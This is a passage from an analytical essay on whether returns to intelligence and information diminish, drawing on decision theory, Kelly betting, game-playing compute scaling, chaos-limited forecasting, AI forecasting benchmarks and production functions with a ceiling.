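So far the first signal has been the most valuable, because the agent began undecided and any evidence could determine its choice. Suppose instead that it begins 90 percent sure that the first state is true. One signal for the other state lowers its confidence only to 69 percent, so it chooses the same action and the signal is worth nothing. Two such signals lower it to 36 percent, and the agent switches actions. With 1,000 points at stake, the first five signals add about 0, 28, 16, 13 and 10 points.

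If each signal takes 10 points off the agent's score, the agent does best to get five signals, which add 68 points and take off 50. An agent that considered only one signal at a time would never get the first, because that signal alone adds less than 10 points.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found a general version of this in 1984. Under conditions that look mild, a very small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that, because free information never hurts, any useful information must then bring increasing returns over some range. When one action is clearly best, a little information changes the probabilities too little to change the choice, so it adds no value. When actions vary smoothly, a little information does shift the choice, but the payoff hardly changes because its curve is nearly flat around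 the best action.

Radner and Stiglitz assumed a finite number of states and signal results, and a later paper, *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, gives conditions for more general cases. Whether returns diminish also depends on how one measures an amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that returns diminish throughout on one natural measure and almost never do on another. According to *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions*, the slow start can also repeat, with returns to processing information picking up again at each point where the agent's choice is about to change.

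A mind that finds its latest efforts worthless therefore can't conclude that further effort would be worthless, because one more signal may change its decision. This gives it a reason to look further ahead before stopping. Moscarini and Smith's result still holds, however. Once a mind with a fixed set of actions has enough independent signals, each additional one is worth less than the last.

### New options and new projects

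Both results assume a fixed set of options. A superintelligence could invent options that nobody has now, and new options change what knowledge is worth.

New options can make information more or less valuable. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) describes a doctor treating an injured hand, which may have a sprain, a simple break or a break that has moved the bone out of place. At first the doctor can only put on a cast or do nothing. If surgery becomes available, and is worth the risk only when the doctor is confident that the bone has moved, then every kind of information becomes at least as valuable as before. Adding gentle exercises as an option can make some information less valuable. They are better than doing nothing for a break but worse for a sprain, so they are a reasonable choice when the doctor is unsure. Before exercises were an option, a doctor who thought a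 sprain and a break equally likely would have benefited from any evidence. Now a small amount of evidence is worthless to that doctor, because exercises remain the best choice whatever it shows.

Likewise, in the signals example, if the agent had a safe third action that earned 850 points in both states, a single signal would no longer be worth getting, since acting on it earns only 800 on average. Technology can have the same effect. A drug that cures every kind of infection removes the need to find out which one the patient has, while a set of drugs that each cure one kind makes the diagnosis essential. Whitmeyer shows that, apart from trivial cases, removing actions never makes information more valuable across the board either.

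De Lara shows that decision problem A makes every kind of information at least as valuable as problem B does exactly when A amounts to B plus a separate decision, with the payoffs of the two added together. An agent that moves from B to A must therefore take on a further project alongside the old one for all information to be sure of keeping or gaining value.

How much this adds depends on whether the projects need the same facts. Ten projects that each have 1,000 points at stake and all depend on one fact are equivalent to a single decision worth 10,000 points, so they justify 25 signals in total. If the ten projects depend on ten unrelated facts, each justifies 15 signals, for a total of 150. A mind that keeps finding new kinds of projects has far more use for knowledge than one whose existing projects only become more important.

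Moscarini and Smith mention a related finding by the statistician Enno Mammen. For any one decision, the value of another observation falls exponentially with the number of observations, n. But if we pick, after each observation, the decision that would benefit most from the next one, that benefit falls only about as fast as 1/n. So more evidence may be nearly worthless for the decision a mind was considering but still useful for another.

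### Thinking as a purchase

Thinking can change a choice just as observing can. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a way for a machine to decide what to think about and for how long. The machine estimates whether a further computation would improve its choice of action enough to justify the time and other resources required. It acts when it finds no computation that would.

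Say a mind knows that plan A will earn 100 points. It thinks plan B is equally likely to earn 70 or 110, and it could work out which by thinking longer. If it acts now, it picks A and earns 100. If it thinks first, half the time it finds that B is better and earns 110, so it can expect 105. The computation is therefore worth 5 points, and the mind should do it if thinking longer would lose it less than that. If the better possibility for B were only 95 points, the mind would pick A either way and the computation would be worth nothing, even though the mind would learn just as much about B. Liu (1999) lists the same two reasons not to compute in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of Russell and Wefald's chapter on the subject. Either the time lost outweighs the gain, or the result can't make a difference.

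Good's theorem extends to thinking. Skyrms shows that an agent can expect thinking that uses no time or other resources to leave its decisions no worse, even if it gets no new evidence and can't say in advance what kind of insight it might have. The agent only has to regard the process as learning, which means its present probabilities must equal the probabilities it expects, on average, to hold afterwards. Someone about to take a drug they know causes delusions would not meet this condition.

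A mind can't follow the rule perfectly, because working out the exact value of every computation would often take more effort than solving the original problem. Machines that use the rule generally estimate the value of one computation at a time. This shortcut has the same weakness that appeared with the signals. If no single computation would change the choice but five together would, a machine that looks only one step ahead stops too soon. A more capable mind might spot such combinations and keep thinking where a simpler one would stop.

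A mind that understands its environment has little reason to seek more information, but it may still gain a great deal from further thought, just as a beginner can after learning the rules of chess.

### How falling costs postpone stopping

The stopping rule compares a gain with a cost, so a mind that has stopped will start again if the cost falls far enough. In the signal example, only the ratio of the stake to the price matters, so cutting the price to a tenth has the same effect on the number of signals as raising the stake tenfold. As long as the price halves every year, the agent should buy about three more signals for the same kind of decision each year than it did the year before.

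Extra signals soon add very little to the agent's results. With 1,000 points at stake and a price of one point per signal, the agent buys 15 signals. When the price falls to a hundredth of a point, it buys 35, spending about a third of a point. Perfect knowledge would then gain it only another 0.03 points. As the price keeps falling, the agent would gather more and more evidence without end, but its results would level off.

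Bostrom describes the extreme case of a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again to be more certain that there are 32, and then build more equipment to check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the machine has no reason to stop if checking uses up nothing it cares about.

The machine keeps checking its paperclips only because it has no better use for its resources. A computer that spends an hour on checking can't spend that hour on something else, so a computation is worth doing only if it is worth more than the best alternative use of the same resources. Cheaper computers don't necessarily lower the value of that alternative. If a mind has many unfinished projects, each will get only a limited amount of thought, however powerful its hardware, but a mind with a single, nearly finished project may think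 about it far longer than the project seems to deserve.

### Kelly's gambler

In all these examples, the agent's success in one decision didn't affect the next. The results are very different when an agent can reinvest its gains. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied a gambler who gets private tips about the outcomes of evenly matched baseball games and can still bet at even odds. If the tips are always right, the gambler bets everything each time and doubles the money with every bet.

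If the tips are sometimes wrong, betting everything gives the highest average winnings but almost certainly ends in ruin, because a single wrong tip takes it all. Kelly's gambler bets a fixed fraction of the money each time. When the tips are right with probability q and wrong with probability p, the fraction that makes the money grow fastest in the long run is q − p. The money then grows like 2 to the power G for each bet, where

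G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

With tips that are right 80 percent of the time, the gambler stakes 60 percent of the money on each game. A win multiplies the money by 1.6 and a loss by 0.4, so it grows by an average of about 21 percent per bet.

G is also the amount of information in each tip, measured in bits. An even-odds game has only two equally likely outcomes, so a tip can carry at most one bit, which limits the gambler's edge per bet to G = 1. The next table shows how the gambler's money typically grows over 100 bets, beside the average winnings of someone who bets one dollar each time.

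| Tips that are right | G, in bits per bet | Reinvesting: money multiplied by | One-dollar bets: average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 7 | $20 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 230 million | $60 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | $98 |
| 99.9% | 0.989 | 5.7 × 10²⁹ | $99.80 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | $100 |

Over 100 bets, going from tips that are right 99 percent of the time to perfect tips is worth two dollars to someone who bets a dollar at a time, but it multiplies the final sum of a gambler who reinvests by about 270. The advantage grows with the number of bets. Compared with tips that are right 99.9 percent of the time, perfect tips leave the reinvesting gambler about twice as rich after 100 bets and about 2,700 times as rich after 1,000. More intelligence can therefore make an unlimited difference to the total even when each decision is already nearly perfect, provided that there are always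 more decisions to make and each success increases the amount at stake in the next.

Reinvestment also changes how much evidence is worth buying. If an agent's stakes double with every decision and the price of signals stays the same, the signal example suggests that about three more signals are worth buying for each decision than for the last. The number still grows with the logarithm of the stakes, as in Moscarini and Smith, but it rises steadily because the stakes grow exponentially.

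Kelly stressed that the gambler must be able to reinvest. He wrote that if the gambler's wife allows him only a dollar a week, he should bet it on whatever offers the highest expected return. The gambler also needs someone willing to keep offering him even odds as he wins. If he started with one dollar and won 60 bets in a row, staking everything each time, he would have more than a quintillion dollars. That is far more than all the money in the world, so the compounding would have to stop before then even if the tips never failed.

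## What is left to work out once an environment is understood

Once a mind understands its world, how much further thought helps depends on the kind of world. Machines have already found the best way to play some games, while mathematics never runs out of theorems. In weather and politics, forecasters often lack facts that no amount of thinking can supply.

### Games

Every chess program has a complete and correct copy of the rules, yet more computing power makes programs play better. Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of about 242 Elo points, enough to score 80 percent of the points against the weaker program. For Go, the gain was 246. Much of the extra power is used to look further ahead. If each side has ten possible moves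 at every turn, a program must check 10,000 lines of play to see four moves ahead and a million to see six.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, used the history of computer chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. For more than 30 years, computers and chess algorithms had improved exponentially, while the ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line. Felten argued that if designing better machines is like playing chess, intelligence would grow barely faster than a straight line. He finds this plausible but says nobody can know for sure.

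The straight line depends on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Felten defends the scale as the natural one for chess because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. That is a good reason to rank chess players this way, but we can learn little from it about how fast machines would get better at designing machines.

In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten gives another argument, which works on any scale. Every chess position has at least one best move, so nobody can play better than a player who always finds one. Felten calls this player God. Suppose Alice makes a mistake in one position out of a hundred and plays fifty moves a game. She plays at least half of her games (about 60 percent) without a mistake. In those games she plays as well as God and can expect half the points. Even if she loses all the others, she scores at least 25 percent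 overall, which puts her within 200 Elo points of perfection. Felten cited Ken Regan's research, which put the perfect rating at around 3600. The best programs were then at 3400 to 3500, so he predicted that progress would flatten within a few years.

Chess programs are still improving. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 of the leading program, released in 2026, is up to 44 rating points stronger than version 18. A 44-point lead means scoring about 56 percent against version 18. But the best programs draw with each other so often that one major computer championship starts its games from risky, unbalanced positions, according to The Spectator Australia.

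In chess played from the normal starting position with plenty of time, extra skill no longer seems to make a difference. Correspondence players may use computers freely and can think about a single move for weeks. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins in the world championship final that ended in August 2025. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, and ten people shared the title. A little over half the games in the next final had finished by August 2026, and all were draws (Tani, 2026). Nobody has proved that perfect chess ends in a draw, but the best players with computers no longer seem to make mistakes serious enough to lose.

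Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved by computer that Othello ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly, although the game has about 10^28 possible positions. Even a smarter program could not guarantee itself more than a draw from the starting position.

A cleverer program might still win more often. Several moves may preserve the draw, and the solution ranks them equally. Against an opponent who makes mistakes, one of them may be much more likely to win, and finding it takes knowledge of the opponent. More thought is therefore useless in a drawn game like Othello only if the opponent also plays perfectly or the player is content with a draw.

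The board game Hex is the clearest example of a machine approaching perfect play. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and measured them against a program that can play perfectly at those sizes. Networks trained with very little compute played no better than random. Past a certain point, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until the best networks matched perfect play and the gains stopped.

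In the rising part of the curve, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones points out that the odds would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. Perhaps extra compute in Hex just gives a player more chances to find a good strategy, although Jones says the matching odds may be a coincidence.

Perfect play took about seven times as much compute for each step up in board size. If that pattern continued up to a 19×19 board, the size used in Go, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much compute as on a 9×9 board. So a mind that had worked out everything on one board could still have an enormous amount to work out on a larger one, even though the rules are the same.

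Jones's experiments were small and early, but later researchers found similar patterns elsewhere. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found that Elo also rises with the logarithm of compute in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Starpilot and Craftax, two single-player video games that generate new levels. They ran every agent on the same set of levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win.

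| Game | Elo points gained with ten times the compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 500 | Jones |
| Go | 246 | Thompson and colleagues |
| Chess | 242 | Thompson and colleagues |
| Starpilot | 241 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Craftax | 224 | Zheng and colleagues |

These figures are only roughly comparable, since each study rated a different group of players and measured compute differently. The best agent in Craftax set a record with a score of 54 percent, which left plenty of room to improve. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that every environment follows a regular law like this.

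A chess program that stops improving doesn't always play perfectly. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that learned chess by playing against itself on limited hardware. Its progress levelled off roughly 400 Elo points below Stockfish 13, a 2021 program, and the plateau was similar whether it made 64 or 400 searches per move. The paper suggests that a larger network, more search during training or more varied practice games might help it improve further. A mind that has stopped improving may likewise have reached the limit of its design while there is still more to work out.

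Progress can also stop mattering long before play is perfect. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat people doesn't need a stronger program.

### Mathematics

Someone who knows all the rules of an environment still needs intelligence to work out what follows from them. Mathematicians work mostly from axioms that have hardly changed in a century, and they need almost no observations, yet many problems stayed open until AI systems settled them in 2026. Noahpinion gives the example of an AI model disproving the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old proposal about which systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. The best models now easily solve many of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

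Some proofs show that a method can hardly be improved. Suppose a computer has to sort a million different names by comparing them two at a time. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2^k arrangements. A million names can start out in about 2^18,500,000 arrangements, so no such method can always finish in fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than about 19 million, so even a vastly superhuman intelligence could not lower that maximum by more than about 3 percent.

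A mind that wanted to speed up its own programs would therefore know not to look for a method that always needs far fewer comparisons. Without the proof, it might have kept looking forever. The proof doesn't rule out sorting faster with better chips, or with methods that don't compare names in pairs, such as dealing them into piles by their letters.

### Are endless truths endlessly useful?

The physicist Freeman Dyson believed that the search for knowledge would never end. In Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, the journalist John Horgan describes Dyson's reasons, which come partly from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Adding one of these statements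 as an axiom still leaves others undecided, so mathematics can go on forever. Dyson thought that physics probably could too, since its laws are mathematical.

The inference from mathematics to physics is weak. The rules of Othello are also mathematical, and a computer has worked out the result of perfect play. Physicists might one day find a complete set of laws, leaving only questions about their consequences. Some of those questions could be undecidable, such as whether an idealised computer with unlimited memory will ever finish a certain calculation. But Gödel's theorem gives no reason to expect an endless supply of new laws.

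Dyson's conclusion is correct in mathematics, but it doesn't follow that the endless truths are worth finding. Simple addition has endless truths too, and nobody needs them all. The value of computation implies that working something out has practical value only if the answer could change what the mind does.

Gödel's undecidable statements cover infinitely many cases at once, but a mind acting in a finite world may need only some of those cases. For example, it may be impossible to prove that a certain program will never stop. But a mind that will run the program for at most a trillion steps only needs to know whether it stops within that limit, and can find out by running it. A finite calculation can answer any question with such a limit, so Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent the mind from finding the answer, though the calculation may take far too long unless the mind has a faster method or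 more time.

Unprovable statements could still be useful as axioms. In 1936, Gödel announced that stronger axioms can enormously shorten the proofs of some statements that the old axioms could already prove. A mind that adopted a new axiom might therefore answer in a minute a practical question that would otherwise take it longer than the age of the universe. It would have to accept the axiom without proving it from the old ones, and a false axiom could lead it to wrong answers. Nobody has shown that there is an endless supply of such useful shortcuts.

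Mathematics gives a mind that wants theorems for their own sake an unlimited reason to keep thinking. To have the same reason, a mind that wants them only as tools would also have to face an unlimited number of decisions that depend on new theorems.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Scientists understand the physics of moving air well, but they can't forecast the weather for a given day next year. In a chaotic system like the atmosphere, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. Suppose the first measurement is wrong by δ and the error doubles every d days. After t days the error is

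δ × 2^(t/d)

Say the forecast is useless once its error reaches Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the longest useful forecast, or forecast horizon:

T = d × log₂(Δ/δ)

How far ahead one can predict grows only with the logarithm of the precision. For example, suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every day and a half, and the forecast becomes useless once it is off by 10 degrees.

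| Error in the first measurement | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 degree | 5 days |
| 0.1 degrees | 10 days |
| 0.01 degrees | 15 days |
| 0.001 degrees | 20 days |
| 0.000001 degrees | 35 days |

Each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by five days. Forecasting a year ahead would require a first measurement accurate to about 10^-72 of a degree, which no instrument could come close to.

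Even this formula, which in principle allows a forecast of any length given enough precision, may be too optimistic for the real atmosphere. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may have a fixed horizon that no precision can extend, because errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, a swirl half as large takes about 63 percent as long to change. Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest swirl they can measure, they therefore extend the forecast by only about 63 percent as much as the previous halving did. As in Walsh's halving sum, the total gain is limited, here to about 2.7 times the first gain. Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks.

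Forecasts have improved a lot within that limit. Thompson and colleagues report that the average error in the US weather service's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. The error fell by about a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in computing power. Satellites and other instruments also improved over those years and probably account for some of the gain. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because nine more tenfold increases would bring the error to zero, which chaos rules out.

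More computing improves weather forecasts because forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how the air moves between them. Making the boxes half as large in each direction takes eight times as much work. Smaller boxes stop helping once most of the error comes from the measurements rather than the calculations. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes a similar argument by a researcher named Lawrence, who concludes that limits on prediction also place a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions. The paper accepts that prediction has limits but replies that humans may be nowhere near them.

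Chaos also means that a mind still needs to observe a system it understands. Even with a perfect model of how air behaves, it would need fresh readings every day, because old readings gradually become less useful for forecasting. More intelligence could help it choose where to put its instruments and how to combine their readings. It could also reduce the need for long forecasts by helping the mind notice changes in time to respond, as a sailor can adjust the sails to each gust without predicting it a week ahead.

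### Forecasting human affairs

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the limit in many areas of life. Their argument, quoted in Noahpinion, relies on irreducible error, which is the error that remains however well a forecaster uses the available evidence. With a fair coin, for instance, nobody can do better than give heads a 50 percent chance. Narayanan and Kapoor believe political events involve a lot of this kind of chance, and they predict that AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

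Heylighen suggests another reason why human affairs are hard to predict. Many things affect one another, and he argues that the number of possible outcomes grows too quickly for any physically possible computer to examine them all. For example, 300 yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10^90 ways, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Heylighen uses this to argue that nobody could write down a complete mathematical description of what an AI should value. But the rapid growth in outcomes fits poorly with his view that a capable mind would soon gain little from more computing power. If there are always more outcomes to examine, a faster mind can examine more of them. A mind also doesn't have to examine everything to do well, as the chess programs show.

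If chance causes most of the error, extra intelligence will hardly help, but if forecasters are overlooking things they could have worked out, it may help a great deal. Past experience gives some support to both explanations. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a forecasting contest in which the best amateurs, known as superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. So most people, including many trained ones, were well short of the limit on how accurate forecasts could be.

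Very long-range forecasts may be hopeless for anyone. The same paper quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in which the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody could have known how.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has tested AI against some of the best human forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professionals easily beat a team of the best AI programs. The AI team's average score was −20.03, where zero means it matched the professionals, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −28.63 to −11.41. In the first months of 2026, the score was −1.25, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' small lead could easily have been luck.

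Individual professionals still do better than individual AI programs. In early 2026, nine of the ten professionals outscored every program. The professionals also did better than the AI team on 64 percent of the questions, but when the AI team did better, its margin was often larger. The questions covered much more than politics, including how many cars Tesla would deliver, so the results only partly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

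A similar result comes from ForecastBench, another test of AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Good Judgment, the company that employs many of these superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical estimate of how those people would do now. The institute acknowledges this and planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

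Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. ForecastBench gives forecasters that price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that by August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had demonstrably beaten it, and 442 had done worse. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if the price already contains nearly all the useful evidence. However, with so many forecasters, some will do well by luck, so Dominus had to require strong evidence of an advantage and could have missed a small one.

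These results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would fail to pull clearly ahead of people, because AI has only drawn level. But it caught up so quickly that their prediction is now much riskier than it looked in 2025. The tie also doesn't prove that both sides have reached the irreducible error, since two equally good forecasters can both miss something that a better one would notice.

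The prediction would fail if AI clearly beat teams of professionals with similar tools on political questions in several tournaments in a row. A five-point lead would show up in a single tournament of about a hundred questions, but a one-point lead would take around 1,300 questions to detect, judging by the spread of scores in early 2026, and might be too small to matter. The strongest support for the prediction would be a tie that lasted for years while newer AI models kept improving at tasks such as mathematics and programming. Even that would show only that people and AI had reached the same limit with the evidence they had, and better evidence might let both do better.

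## When the shortage is of something other than intelligence

A mind may need more than better evidence before further thought helps it. Building a bridge takes steel, machines, energy and time as well as a plan. Economists call two inputs complementary when more of one makes the other more useful. If one is scarce, adding more of the other achieves little.

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposes that people think about how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence". His example is that hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and lists five things that would still limit them.

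| Limiting factor | Example | What intelligence might do about it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time, and many have to follow one another | Find laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | Help build a bigger particle accelerator |
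| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies that attract one another by gravity can move chaotically | Forecast only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials | Improve the trials, or make them less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

A mind that already understands its environment needs little more data, but that understanding doesn't speed up physical processes. If a project takes five years of thinking and five years of building, thinking a thousand times faster shortens it from ten years to just over five.

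Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these shortages eventually. In biology, he estimates that about one major discovery a year, often of a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. His reasons are that the same few people often make several of them, that they often come from small projects nobody thought promising, and that many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Researchers spent part of that time on experiments to find out what CRISPR does, so a shortage of intelligence can't account for the whole delay.

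Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI. He thinks this will matter less than people might imagine, because other shortages will eventually limit what the extra intelligence can do.

### A production function with a ceiling

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, put the idea into an equation. They divide the economy into a physical part, which needs a body or a machine on the spot, and an intelligence part, which covers everything that people or AI can do remotely. If P is physical capacity and I is intelligence, output is

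Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight of the physical part, between 0 and 1, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when ρ is negative and substitutes when it is between 0 and 1, in which case enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

The simplest case has equal weights and ρ = −1, which turns the equation into

Y = 2PI/(P + I)

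If intelligence starts at P, output is P. Raising intelligence to 10P lifts output to 1.82P, and raising it to 100P lifts output to 1.98P. Output never reaches 2P, because it equals 2P times the fraction I/(P + I), which is always less than 1.

Other values of τ and ρ give very different results. In Kording and Marinescu's own baseline, ρ is about −2/3 and the physical part has a weight of only 0.2. They also try ρ = 1/4, which makes the inputs substitutes. The table shows output as a multiple of P.

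| Intelligence | Equal weights, ρ = −1 | Baseline, ρ = −2/3 | Substitutes, ρ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10P | 1.82 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100P | 1.98 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000P | 1.998 | 10.5 | 487 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 11.2 | none |

Whether there is a ceiling depends on whether ρ is negative, and nobody has measured ρ directly. Kording and Marinescu take its value from estimates of how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with equipment. They chose the weight of 0.2 for illustration, so the ceiling of 11.2 is not a forecast.

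Their other evidence shows that returns to intelligence have so far diminished. Research productivity has fallen by 8 to 10 percent a year as the number of researchers has grown. In a 2024 US survey, users of generative AI reported that it saved them 5.4 percent of their working time. But diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling. The harmonic series, for example, grows without limit even though each term is smaller than the last. We can also infer little about a superintelligence from the chatbots of 2024.

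The case that intelligence and physical capacity are complements is strongest for tasks that plainly need both. Nobody can cook a meal from a recipe alone, however good the recipe. If intelligence can't replace physical capacity in such tasks, and physical capacity stays fixed, output has a ceiling whatever the exact value of ρ.

### What a mind cannot get by changing itself

A program might rewrite itself in a few hours, but it would know no more about the outside world afterwards. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses this point against Bostrom's argument that a machine could rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence. Benthall concentrates on prediction, because nearly every goal requires it, and starts from Bayes' rule for updating beliefs:

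P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

The left side is the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. It depends on how probable H was beforehand (the prior), how well H predicts the data, and how probable the data were overall. An agent could therefore predict better in four ways:

- **Accuracy.** It can calculate the formula more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
- **Speed.** It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
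- **The prior.** It would do better with a prior closer to the truth, but it can't choose one intelligently without using data.
- **Data.** This has no fixed limit, but the agent has to interact with the world to get more.

For example, suppose a coin comes up heads either 60 percent or 40 percent of the time, and both are equally likely at first. After ten tosses with six heads, a perfect reasoner is 69 percent sure that the coin favours heads. No change to its program can justify more confidence. To be 99 percent sure, it needs heads to lead tails by twelve overall, which will take about 50 more tosses on average if the coin does favour heads.

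Benthall's argument works for the coin because the calculation is easy. In science, people often have the data long before they find the right explanation. Johannes Kepler worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse from observations Tycho Brahe had already made. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would have considered the ellipse from the start, but a real mind has to think of it, so better thinking can still improve its predictions.

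Benthall also argues that if improvements become harder to find in proportion to the mind's intelligence, its intelligence rises at a nearly constant rate, which rules out an explosion but not unlimited growth. He accepts that his argument isn't decisive, since it depends on how hard data and hardware are to get in the mind's environment.

### A simulated search

Experiments take time even for a mind that always knows which one to run next. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated an agent that tests hypotheses one at a time. The simulation includes 100 hypotheses that can help the agent. Whether one of them does depends on which others the agent has already adopted, and the agent can test some only after confirming others. Most versions also include hypotheses that never help. Each test takes a fixed amount of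 time and gives a yes or a no.

In the simulation, intelligence is the chance that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. Luuk compared five levels of intelligence in six settings, with 100 runs of each combination, and measured how long the agent took to make every gain open to it. The table gives the average times for three of the levels.

| Setting | Picks the best 10% of the time | 90% of the time | Always |
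|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| 70% known, three duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| 10% known, nine duds per real hypothesis, fast tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| The same, with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| 10% known, nine duds per real hypothesis, slow tests | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
| The same, with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

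A slow test takes 100 units of time, and every other test takes one unit. Approval delays make ten key hypotheses take 20 times as long to test in the fast setting and five times as long in the slow setting.

Greater intelligence speeds up the search much more at low levels than near the top. An agent that picks the best hypothesis 90 percent of the time searches 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast as one that does so 10 percent of the time. An agent that always picks the best hypothesis finishes only 2 to 12 percent faster than the one at 90 percent.

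The small gain at the top follows almost entirely from how Luuk defined intelligence. If a share r of the available hypotheses would help, an agent with intelligence β picks a helpful one with probability

β + (1 − β)r

At β = 0.9 this is already at least 90 percent, so perfect choice can raise it by at most a ninth. The simulation illustrates what happens when a mind already chooses its experiments almost perfectly, but it gives no evidence about whether any real mind is close to that point.

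Luuk describes the simulation as a minimal model that isn't meant to replicate real AI. It represents intelligence as a single number, so the agent can't use one result to judge another hypothesis or look several steps ahead. Real experiments can also give more than a yes or a no, and the measured speedup depends on when timing stops. Luuk says the strongest assumption is that a test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. The simulation leaves out better instruments, which could make later tests much faster.

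That omission matters because an agent that already chooses well would gain far more from an instrument that speeds up tests than from choosing perfectly. With slow tests, perfect choice cuts the search from 979 units of time to 902. An instrument that made each test ten times as fast would cut it to about 98, plus the time needed to build the instrument.

### Copies, speed and vast data

Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that machines would still bring large gains even if individual minds are already close to Chollet's bound. People can add artificial minds by building more data centres, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. Computers can also take in far more data than people and process it much faster.

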